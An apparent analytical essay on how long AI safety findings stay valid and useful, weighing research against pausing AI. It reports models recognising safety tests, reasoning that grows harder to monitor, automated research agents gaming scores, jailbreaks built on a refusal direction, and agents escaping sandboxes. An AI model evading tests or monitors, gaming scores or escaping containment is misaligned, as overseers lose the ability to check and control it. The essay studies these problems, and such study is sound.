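Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cells and bacteria, check that each is correctly identified, and supply them to other laboratories. Scientists are more likely to deposit important materials, so a simple comparison would overstate the centres' effect. Furman and Stern therefore studied cases where an entire collection moved to a centre years after the original research, for example because its previous host had lost funding. They compared citations to the associated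 papers before and after the move with citations to similar papers whose materials had not moved. Citations rose by more than half. The findings were already in print, but after the move other scientists could get the materials and trust that they were genuine.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the opposite change. The company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did. It charged for access to its data and restricted commercial use until the public project sequenced the same genes, which took about two years at most. Williams found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on Celera's genes than on comparable genes that were public from the start. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, so even a short period of limited access can have lasting effects.

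Celera's restrictions came from contracts and database rights, not gene patents, so they don't show that patents prevent researchers from building on findings. Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had no important average effect on later research. One plausible explanation is that a patent application makes the gene sequence public, so other scientists can at least read it.

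Both studies of access count papers and products connected with particular materials or genes. If scientists who avoided Celera's genes studied others instead, science as a whole lost less than 20 to 30 percent. Similarly, a burst of follow-up papers on a safety method can overstate the gain to the field, because some of the researchers would otherwise have worked on a different method.

For AI safety, these results suggest that it is better to publish a method with its code, data and the models needed to test it than to leave it with one company's team. The method would then survive the team's departure, and others could improve it. They would still need enough skill and computing power, and often access to advanced models that companies don't share. If another laboratory was three months from finding the same method, publishing it puts the whole field only three months ahead, however long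 the paper lasts.

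## Whether AI safety findings stay useful and get used

Mendel's results were true throughout the 34 years in which biologists made little use of them. A safety finding could go unused in the same way, and it could also stop applying as AI systems change. So it helps to ask separately whether a finding is still true, whether it applies to the systems developers now build, and whether developers use it. For example, a correct result may describe a type of AI that nobody builds any more, and a monitoring method that works on the newest models may be left switched off. Developers can also keep using a method after it has stopped working, which may be worse than having no method, because people trust it.

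Economists used patent fees to estimate how fast research loses value. Safety research has no equivalent, so the evidence has to come from following individual lines of work.

### Training on human preferences

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published a way to train an AI towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to behave in ways the reward model scored highly. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip.

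Language models soon replaced simulated robots at the frontier of AI, but developers kept using the method. In 2022 OpenAI had people compare written answers instead of clips to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, then used the method again for ChatGPT. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat in 2023. Anthropic's training data for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, still includes preference data for reinforcement learning.

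Developers have since replaced parts of the method. AI systems now make many of the comparisons, and a popular variant from 2023, direct preference optimisation, doesn't use a separate reward model. The idea that people can often recognise a good answer even if they can't define one has lasted nine years. If safety findings lost 12 percent of their usefulness a year, as Caballero and Jaffe estimated for inventions around 1990, this one would have less than a third of its usefulness left. It has clearly done better, but it is the field's best-known success, so it tells us little about the average finding.

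Preference training may stop working when people can no longer tell which answer is better. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if people's judgement of a task is systematically flawed, training an AI to win their approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers would probably still be using preference training even then, because it makes models more pleasant to use.

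### Reading a model's internal features

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would match a concept a person can understand, so that they could use the entries to detect, for example, that a model was being deceptive. Many of them spent much of 2023 and 2024 working on sparse autoencoders.

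In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards). They trained two kinds of detector on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. One kind could use only a small number of entries from the autoencoders' dictionary. The other was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The team expected the dictionary to help, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data.

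The detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probes, which worked surprisingly well and took little compute. Sparse autoencoders helped the DeepMind team spot accidental patterns in its data, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could do this about as well. Other groups had disappointing results when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models' behaviour or remove knowledge from them. The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

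Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better detector, so the result is stronger evidence against using interpretability for this task than against sparse autoencoders. He sees more promise in cases where researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolate it. In one such experiment, he and his colleagues stopped a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies, without using any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than it had seemed, but he still thinks the approach could solve harder cases.

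Later work has strengthened doubts about the dictionaries themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A dictionary can therefore reproduce a model's activations fairly well while listing mostly the wrong features.

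Simple probes have fared better. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe monitors Claude Opus 5's activations on every request and sends anything suspicious to a second model to examine. The most useful result of the DeepMind experiment may therefore have been its evidence for probes, which it had included only for comparison. Some people still defend sparse autoencoders as a way to generate hypotheses about a model, but few now expect them to give a complete account of what is happening inside it.

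### Tests that models recognise

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were from tests. Their main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

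The models scored between 76 and 89 percent. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, with scores rising from 76 to 89 percent for Anthropic's models, from 78 to 83 for OpenAI's and from 76 to 87 for Google's. Part of Anthropic's rise may be due to size, since its lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller type of model than the others. The transcripts also affected the scores. Every model rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of other models, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in ratings.

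Recognising a test when asked, noticing one unprompted, and behaving better because of it are three different things. There is some evidence that models notice tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of some runs, and a report from Anthropic that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect on behaviour is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

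A test can lose its value in this way without anyone finding a mistake in it. Companies can run the same test on each new model and get the same reassuring score, even if earlier models scored well because they behaved well and later ones do so because they recognise the test. Readable reasoning may be similarly short-lived. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that it was "fragile", and according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of the company's newest model has become harder to monitor.

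Researchers can replace a test that is no longer useful, but it isn't easy. OpenAI researchers proposed taking real conversations and having the model under test write a new final reply, so that everything before it is authentic. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine messages and found that traces of the original model still affected the ratings. Researchers can also find and suppress the part of a model's activations that reflects awareness of being tested. Several groups have found that this changes how models behave in safety tests. If interpretability proves reliable, it could keep tests useful for longer, at least for people with access to a model's internals.

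### Whether benchmarks measure safety

Even a test that no model recognises may measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks were measuring general capability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on a range of capability tests into a single capability score for each model, which explained about 71 percent of the variation in those test scores. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score, with a correlation of 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse.

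| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to logic questions chosen to fool models (ANLI) | 0.82 |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Winning users' votes against other models (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks refined by another AI | −0.43 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

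For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a company could raise those scores by training a bigger model and present the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

If a safety property correlates highly with general capability, capability researchers will improve it anyway, and a safety researcher who works on it brings the improvement forward by a few months at best. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. A benchmark's correlation with capability can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI may have measured something distinct from general ability in earlier models before it became another test of it.

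The method can't show why two scores rise together. Companies that can afford to train larger models can also afford more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability didn't improve safety. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and most were quite small.

Newer work suggests that how closely a safety test tracks general capability depends on how the test is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Models' average accuracy on the two kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16.

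R-Judge's official score has a further problem. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labels everything unsafe catches all of them, and its warnings are correct as often as records are unsafe. If that share is π, its score is

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

About 53 percent of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

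Some findings don't last because they were never true. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off in their first seven models between recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Any work built on the early result would have been wasted, even if AI had not changed.

Safety work probably matters most on problems that get worse as AI becomes more capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable agents are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. It also finds that instructing agents to be safe typically reduces unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 percent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people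 may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can help to design weapons and GPT-2 can't. Capability research will not solve such problems as a by-product, so safety work on them is harder to replace.

### Whether safety research adds up

One sceptical view is that alignment research produces many separate results that never add up to a justified belief that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain how this could happen when AI systems do the research, though much of their argument also applies to human researchers.

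Researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable AI would misbehave, because that would mean giving it the chance to cause a disaster. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately made deceptive, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. They must also combine these judgements into an overall estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even if every individual result is right, because the results share assumptions.

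As an invented example, suppose five tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that the model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, its chance of passing all five rises to about 5 percent. A sixth test of the same kind would barely reduce that chance, so the field would keep producing valid findings without making AI much safer.

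Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this process, because releasing a misaligned AI might be what exposes the mistake. They expect automated research to make the problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Some of these will be unlike the mistakes human reviewers know to look for.

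*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. The study assigned a team of five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to each of ten known problems, including deception, flattery and obedience to jailbreaks. The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small language model for about half an hour and received a score based on several benchmarks. They could see one another's results and had up to 48 hours to improve on them. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's behaviour, training on benchmark data or seriously damaging the small model's other abilities.

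The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top method for each problem also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Most also reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

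Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal every time, after a little over six hours of work on average. This isn't a fair contest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours and a single try, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the low cost is striking. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in fees for the AI model, less than the $1,200 that one person earned for eight hours. (This leaves out the computing power for training.)

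The results show that safety research can accumulate where people already agree on how to measure a problem. They don't address the problems that concern Bowkis and colleagues, which nobody knows how to score. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model that did the research. They also haven't tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a fix might not last until the end of the same model's training.

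### When later research becomes cheap

If AI agents can do safety research for a few dollars an hour, many of today's findings may be worth less than they cost. A finding that saves 1,000 hours of work is worth $150,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people, but only $4,000 at the agents' $4 an hour. Cheap research also shortens the lead a finding gives. In the earlier example of a method found in year 3 instead of year 7, agents that could find it in year 5 would cut the lead from four years to two.

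A finding that makes later research more productive becomes more valuable if automation increases the amount of that research. Suppose a finding raises the output of all later work by 10 percent. If the field goes on to do ten years' worth of work at today's rate, the finding adds one year's worth, or ten if automation raises the total to 100 years' worth.

Chen and colleagues found signs of both effects. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. New human ideas of this kind therefore seem easy to replace. But in a run on flattery, removing the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that the agents closed, from 29 percent to 21 percent. The researchers tried each version only once, so the difference may be partly chance. The difference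 could also understate the value of earlier findings, since the model had probably read many of the same papers in training.

The agents relied heavily on a few published results. Ninety-eight percent of their methods for reducing flattery built on an approach from 2023. They often based jailbreaks on a 2024 discovery that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Those findings have become more useful now that agents can try hundreds of variations on them. But relying on a published approach could also keep the agents from trying others if it is a dead end.

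Good measurements seem to gain the most value as agents make research cheaper, because agents need them as targets. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so each problem needed several benchmarks. People still have to notice new kinds of failure and work out how to test for them. This fits Ord's view that early work on a field's direction can be worth more than early work on specific problems. The need for good measurements also makes it a serious loss when tests wear out, because agents that work towards a test that models recognise will produce models that are good at passing it.

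How much of this matters depends on whether automated research arrives well before dangerous AI. Chen and colleagues tried a version closer to real development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The score covered only the ten known problems, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, so this is still far from automating the whole job.

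### Safer methods and riskier choices

A safety finding can be true, applicable and in daily use and still leave the danger unchanged. In 2022, Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model of AI competition that shows how this can happen. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains the model, in which companies choose between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lets them build the same system with less risk or a more powerful system with the same risk. If a rival might build the more powerful system, a company that chooses to reduce risk could lose the race.

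Economists call this risk compensation. It also happens with seat belts and bicycle helmets, where it usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition makes risk compensation stronger, and in the model the effect can cancel the whole benefit.

A simple formula, different from the one in the model, shows when more safety knowledge lowers risk. Let a system's risk be P / A, where P is its performance and A is the state of safety knowledge, and suppose the available hardware limits performance to 25. A fairly careful company accepts a risk of 20 percent, so when A is 100, it builds a system with a performance of 20. If A rises to 110, the company raises performance to 22 and the risk stays at 20 percent. If A instead doubles to 200, the company can raise performance only to 25, so the risk falls to 12.5 percent. A reckless company would build at the limit from the start, so its risk would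 fall from 25 percent to about 23 percent with the small improvement and to 12.5 percent with the large one.

The same odd result holds in Trager's model. Small safety improvements help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already building the most powerful systems they can. Companies that hold back for safety may respond to a small improvement by holding back less, and only a large improvement is certain to help. Like the hardware limit in the example, a law that limited performance would let small improvements reduce risk too.

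Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies compensate. In Gan's model, three racing companies offset about a quarter of a safety gain, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety research could lead firms to hold back. Trager's result also assumes that companies know how risky their systems are, since a company that has no idea of its risk can't adjust its speed to match.

Companies may not adopt safety methods that make a product slower or less capable. People in the field call this loss of speed or capability the safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which Trager wrote with Mckay Jensen and Nicholas Emery-Xu, shows that whether cheaper computing power makes the loss easier to accept depends on whether computing power does more for safety or for performance. Subsidising a company often improves safety if the company is much more careful than its rivals, but can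 often do harm if it is only somewhat more careful.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who are in a hurry but reasonable. As their systems become more useful, each further improvement is worth less to them, so they are willing to give up more usefulness for safety. This is the reverse of risk compensation, because developers use part of a gain in capability to make their systems safer. It seems plausible for a company with a comfortable lead, but a company that is level with a rival gets more from each improvement and may not be able to give up any usefulness for safety.

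### Safety findings that speed up AI

Developers have most readily adopted safety methods that cost them little. Linear probes take little compute to run, and preference training makes models more useful, which offsets its cost. That usefulness is also a concern, because preference training helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, whose success drew money and people into building more capable AI.

In the deadline model, a finding that saves w years of safety research but brings dangerous AI d years closer has a net value of roughly w − d years. A method that saves two years of research and brings dangerous AI six months closer is a net gain of about a year and a half. If it saved only three months of research, it would be harmful, however long it remained useful. Both w and d are smaller if someone else would soon have developed the method anyway, as Christiano thought was true of preference training.

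One effect can also outlast the other. Extra investment in AI may lead to slower growth later, as Christiano expected, which would recover some of the lost time. Or the safety benefit may fade first. If preference training stops working on superhuman systems, it will have helped developers reach those systems sooner without making them safe.

This trade-off makes it hard to choose research by how likely companies are to use it, because commercial value makes a finding more likely both to be adopted and to speed up AI. Research on detecting deception or building better tests is probably less likely to speed up AI than research on making models follow instructions, but companies have less reason to pay for it.

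Automated safety research could also have a large spillover into capability research. Agents that can propose, test and improve a training method in a few hours could do the same for capability, where benchmarks are easier to build and results come back faster. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, especially if the most serious failures appear only when an AI works for days at a time.

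## How the difference in durability should weigh

People who accept that both delay and safety research can lose value before the deadline still disagree about where the next dollar or researcher should go. They differ on which kinds of research they expect to be missing at the deadline, and on whether using restraint now leaves less of it for later.

### Knowledge that needs nobody's consent

A treaty to pause AI has to survive every change of government in the countries that signed it, and one large country that refuses to join can make it nearly worthless. Safety research avoids both problems, because a group can publish a method this year without a rival's permission, and the method remains available if the treaty collapses. Carlsmith points out that even a company that drops out of the race can keep publishing safety research, and could devote more of its resources to it. He expects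 technical work to matter in many possible futures, whether or not AI development is much restrained.

But developers still have to adopt what researchers publish. If a method makes their systems slower or weaker, getting them to adopt it may require a law or an agreement that binds everyone, which would depend on the same kind of political support as a pause.

Risk compensation can also undo the benefit of safety knowledge. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than are good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. Suppose a company's head would launch a superintelligent AI if the chance of it killing everyone were below 40 percent (an invented threshold). At 60 percent, the company waits. If a new method cuts the chance to 30 percent, the company launches,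 and humanity faces a 30 percent risk that it would otherwise have avoided for at least a while.

### Research that more people can't hurry

If a safety finding also speeds up AI, subtracting the time it loses from the research time it saves assumes that all research is interchangeable. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to this assumption in 2022, distinguishing parallel research, which many people can do at once, from serial research, which Larsen and colleagues cited as a reason for buying time.

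In his example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings dangerous AI two years closer. It has done nine tenths of the research, but the 25-year serial pieces will finish a year too late.

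In the deadline model, this adds a second condition. If L is the length of the longest serial project, research finishes in time only if

W ≤ (1 + s) × (T + m) and L ≤ T + m.

Extra researchers raise s, which appears only in the first condition, so when L is 25 and T is 24, no amount of hiring will help, but a one-year delay will.

In the catch-up calculation from Gan's inputs, however, a 12-month pause postpones dangerous AI by only 5.2 months, so a serial project gains 5.2 months rather than a full year. For parallel research, developers can offset some of the lost time by moving idle computing power to safety during the pause, but that may not help a project that is waiting on one person's next idea. The serial-research case for delay therefore depends especially heavily on the delay lasting.

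Soares thinks that observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for understanding minds is mostly serial. He compares finding those concepts to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation of researchers on slightly wrong ideas before anyone can see the mistakes. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he argues, five years won't be enough no matter how large the field becomes.

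He offered the numbers as a simplification, and nobody knows how much of the remaining work is serial. One commenter noted that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering often speeds up dramatically in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. Chen and colleagues have since used agents to show that some alignment research is highly parallel, but only on problems that people already knew how to score.

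Automation might also shorten the serial projects. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in two and a half years, if it didn't have to wait for experiments. Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research safely largely because he considers human researchers too scarce and slow for the harder versions of the problem.

People who don't trust automated research, or who expect little from alignment research today, need restraint to last much longer. Carlsmith describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares to halt AI development and use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment. He expects most versions of this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements, and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain.

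### Using restraint early or saving it

Suppose alignment needs 50 years of work at today's rate and dangerous AI is ten years away. Doubling the rate of research gives 20 years' worth of work by the deadline, and adding a two-year delay gives 24, which is still less than half of what is needed. Some people who expect a gap this large value a short delay mainly as a way to get a longer one. Governments could use the time to count chips, train inspectors and test ways of verifying an agreement.

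Carlsmith gives another reason why restraint might build on itself. In Carlsmith's example, each of two countries believes that the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. This calculation uses invented values of 1 for a future the country leads, 0.8 for a shared future, 0.5 for one its rival leads, and 0 for extinction. If the rival holds back, the country does better by holding back too, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, while rushing is worth 0.5. If the rival rushes, the country does better by rushing, which is worth 0.35 with an even chance of winning, while holding back is worth 0.2.

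Each country therefore does best by copying the other, and a short pause could help if it convinces both that the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does. But the game is a stag hunt only if both governments take the danger seriously. A government that puts its own risk at 5 percent expects 0.95 from rushing and can't get more than 0.8 from a shared future.

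The opposite advice is to save the pause until shortly before AI becomes dangerous. If voters and companies will tolerate only one year-long pause, using it too early means there can't be one in the months that matter most. By the catch-up calculation, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period leaves 5.2 months of delay, while the same pause a year later leaves 9.3. On delay alone, waiting is better if the chance of still getting the pause then is above 56 percent. If research is also more productive in the late months, and developers can contain the systems they study, waiting can be worthwhile even at lower odds.

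However, enforcement gets harder in the meantime. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause that begins later would therefore have to cover smaller, cheaper projects from the start. Carlsmith adds that the danger of engineered pandemics may grow as AI spreads the relevant skills, which is another argument for pausing earlier.

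Political support may not run out with use, either. Carlsmith thinks it could grow sharply once AI starts to transform people's lives. He also thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause that either solves alignment or collapses. He would prefer safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, so that developers stop when they fail to meet them and continue when they succeed. Nobody would then have to guess in advance when to pause.

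### The case against a pause

In a 2023 forum debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposed a pause in AI development. She argued that alignment researchers learn by trying ideas on new models, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and that a pause would have left them with models no more powerful than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had relied mostly on theory, and she thought the results had been poor or even misleading. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

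She also expected any real pause to be partial. Countries outside it would keep developing AI, and chips would keep improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. She thought that if a pause ended all at once, the sudden jump in capability would be more dangerous than steady progress.

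These two objections are stronger together. In the calculation from Gan's inputs, developers make up 6.8 months after a 12-month pause. If paused research is as productive as normal research, the field is still 5.2 months ahead. But if researchers learn only half as much without new models, the pause yields six months' worth of work and catch-up removes 6.8, leaving the field 0.8 months behind. For a pause like this to help, paused research has to be at least 57 percent as productive as the later research it replaces.

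Belrose's claim that research would stall was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, which would leave little to learn from it. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes in 2026 give researchers much more to study, and OpenAI quickly found new weaknesses when it searched for them during its September pause. The record before 2020 is also a poor guide to research during a pause, because researchers then had no general-purpose language model, while a pause would leave them with the best ones available. Her worry would become more serious again if a pause lasted long enough for researchers to learn most of what they could from those models.

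Another participant in the debate said Belrose was attacking a straw man, since nobody wanted to pause for a while and then remove every limit. A temporary pause was meant to give governments time to agree on lasting rules. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't ensure that anything follows it.

She would have opposed even a perfectly durable pause because, by her estimates, it would be worse than none. In the comments, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if efforts to enforce a global halt succeeded, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent could accept her figure for tyranny and still favor the pause. Carlsmith also takes the danger of concentrated power seriously. He thinks limits on computing power could probably hold for at least a few years,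 but that stopping all secret research on algorithms would require frightening levels of surveillance.

### Why each may need the other

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith separates safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, from capability restraint, the ability to hold back when that isn't yet possible. A third ability, risk evaluation, lets developers judge which situation they are in. On this view, a year of restraint and a year of research can't replace each other, because developers who stop have to stay stopped until they learn how to continue safely, and even those who learn quickly may run into danger before they are ready if they can't stop.

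Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this distinction in *Against racing to AGI*. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, which are of little use if the developer would release the system whatever the results. Other methods, such as those for controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, work only up to some level of capability, so someone has to be able to stop development there. A finding can thus remain true and applicable but lose most of its value because developers no longer hold back.

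Racing also slows safety research, because researchers have less time with each generation of models and companies have a reason to move people and computing power from safety to capability. In the deadline model, a race therefore lowers both T and the rate of research. If it cuts the time left from ten years to five and the rate by a fifth, the field does four years' worth of work instead of ten.

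Delay and safety knowledge can also interfere with each other. If a pause is to end when AI is safe enough, someone has to check whether it is. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. Carlsmith sees no obvious equivalent between rival powers, because an international body that examined the leader's methods might leak them. Hidden projects elsewhere would then advance faster, and the pause couldn't last as long. Governments could avoid this by never approving anything, but then they would have no planned way to end the pause.

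How long to delay depends on how quickly research is reducing the danger. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure comes from a 0.1 percent yearly background risk of other existential catastrophes, and the upper figure allows for the roughly 0.75 percent of people who die each year, whom a safe superintelligence might save. He thinks research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

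Bostrom's timing paper uses a much higher death rate, about 2.5 percent a year, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's support for speeding up AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom has said that the paper's focus on people alive today may be part of a more plausible view, but he doesn't claim that it is the correct focus overall.

### Which deadline to prepare for

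The best use of money and people also depends on when dangerous AI is likely to arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means the expected effect of an effort if a particular date is right, so people still have to multiply it by the probability they give that date.

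For preventing an AI takeover, Forethought thinks leverage is probably highest when the deadline is two to ten years away. Within that range, experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately have the most leverage on shorter deadlines, for which few others are prepared. Funders have more leverage on longer ones, because building organisations and training people who can use large sums well takes years. If the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, keeps growing at its historical rate of 10 to 25 percent a year, it will be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. For other work, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, Forethought tentatively favours preparing for deadlines more than ten years away.

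The comparison also depends on how valuable the future would be without a takeover. The two people who made the estimates judged that such a future would be 29 or 54 percent more valuable if the deadline were 2035 instead of 2027, mostly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to take control. A researcher would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by that much more in the 2027 world for work there to have the higher leverage. Forethought presents this as a rough research note, and the estimators say they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

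Durability therefore matters more to funders preparing for 2035 than to researchers doing urgent work on the next few models.

A pause, though, doesn't have all the advantages of a naturally late deadline. Forethought expects slower takeoffs in later years partly because late arrival would mean that AI is hard to improve, and a pause doesn't make it harder to improve. In the calculation from Gan's inputs, a pause shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to 11.2, so the world gets more time before takeoff but less time once AI systems are doing most of the research.

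### A corrected price for each year

The per-year comparison can take durability into account by dividing the cost of each option by the share of it that survives to the deadline:

cost per surviving year = cost per year / surviving share.

The surviving share of a delay is what remains after reversal and catch-up, while for accelerating safety work it is the share of the extra work that others would not have done in time. The chance that others would have done the work doesn't reduce the value of delay in the same way, because a delay gives the whole field more time, whichever researchers use it.

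Suppose a year of delay costs $10 billion and an extra year's worth of safety research costs $15 billion. Delay looks cheaper. But if only 44 percent of it survives, as in the calculation for a 12-month pause with full catch-up, each surviving year costs $22.7 billion. Whether that is still the better purchase depends on how replaceable the research is. (The costs are invented, as are the shares for research.)

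| | Cost per year ($ billion) | Share that survives | Cost per surviving year | Cost if a tenth of findings also go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
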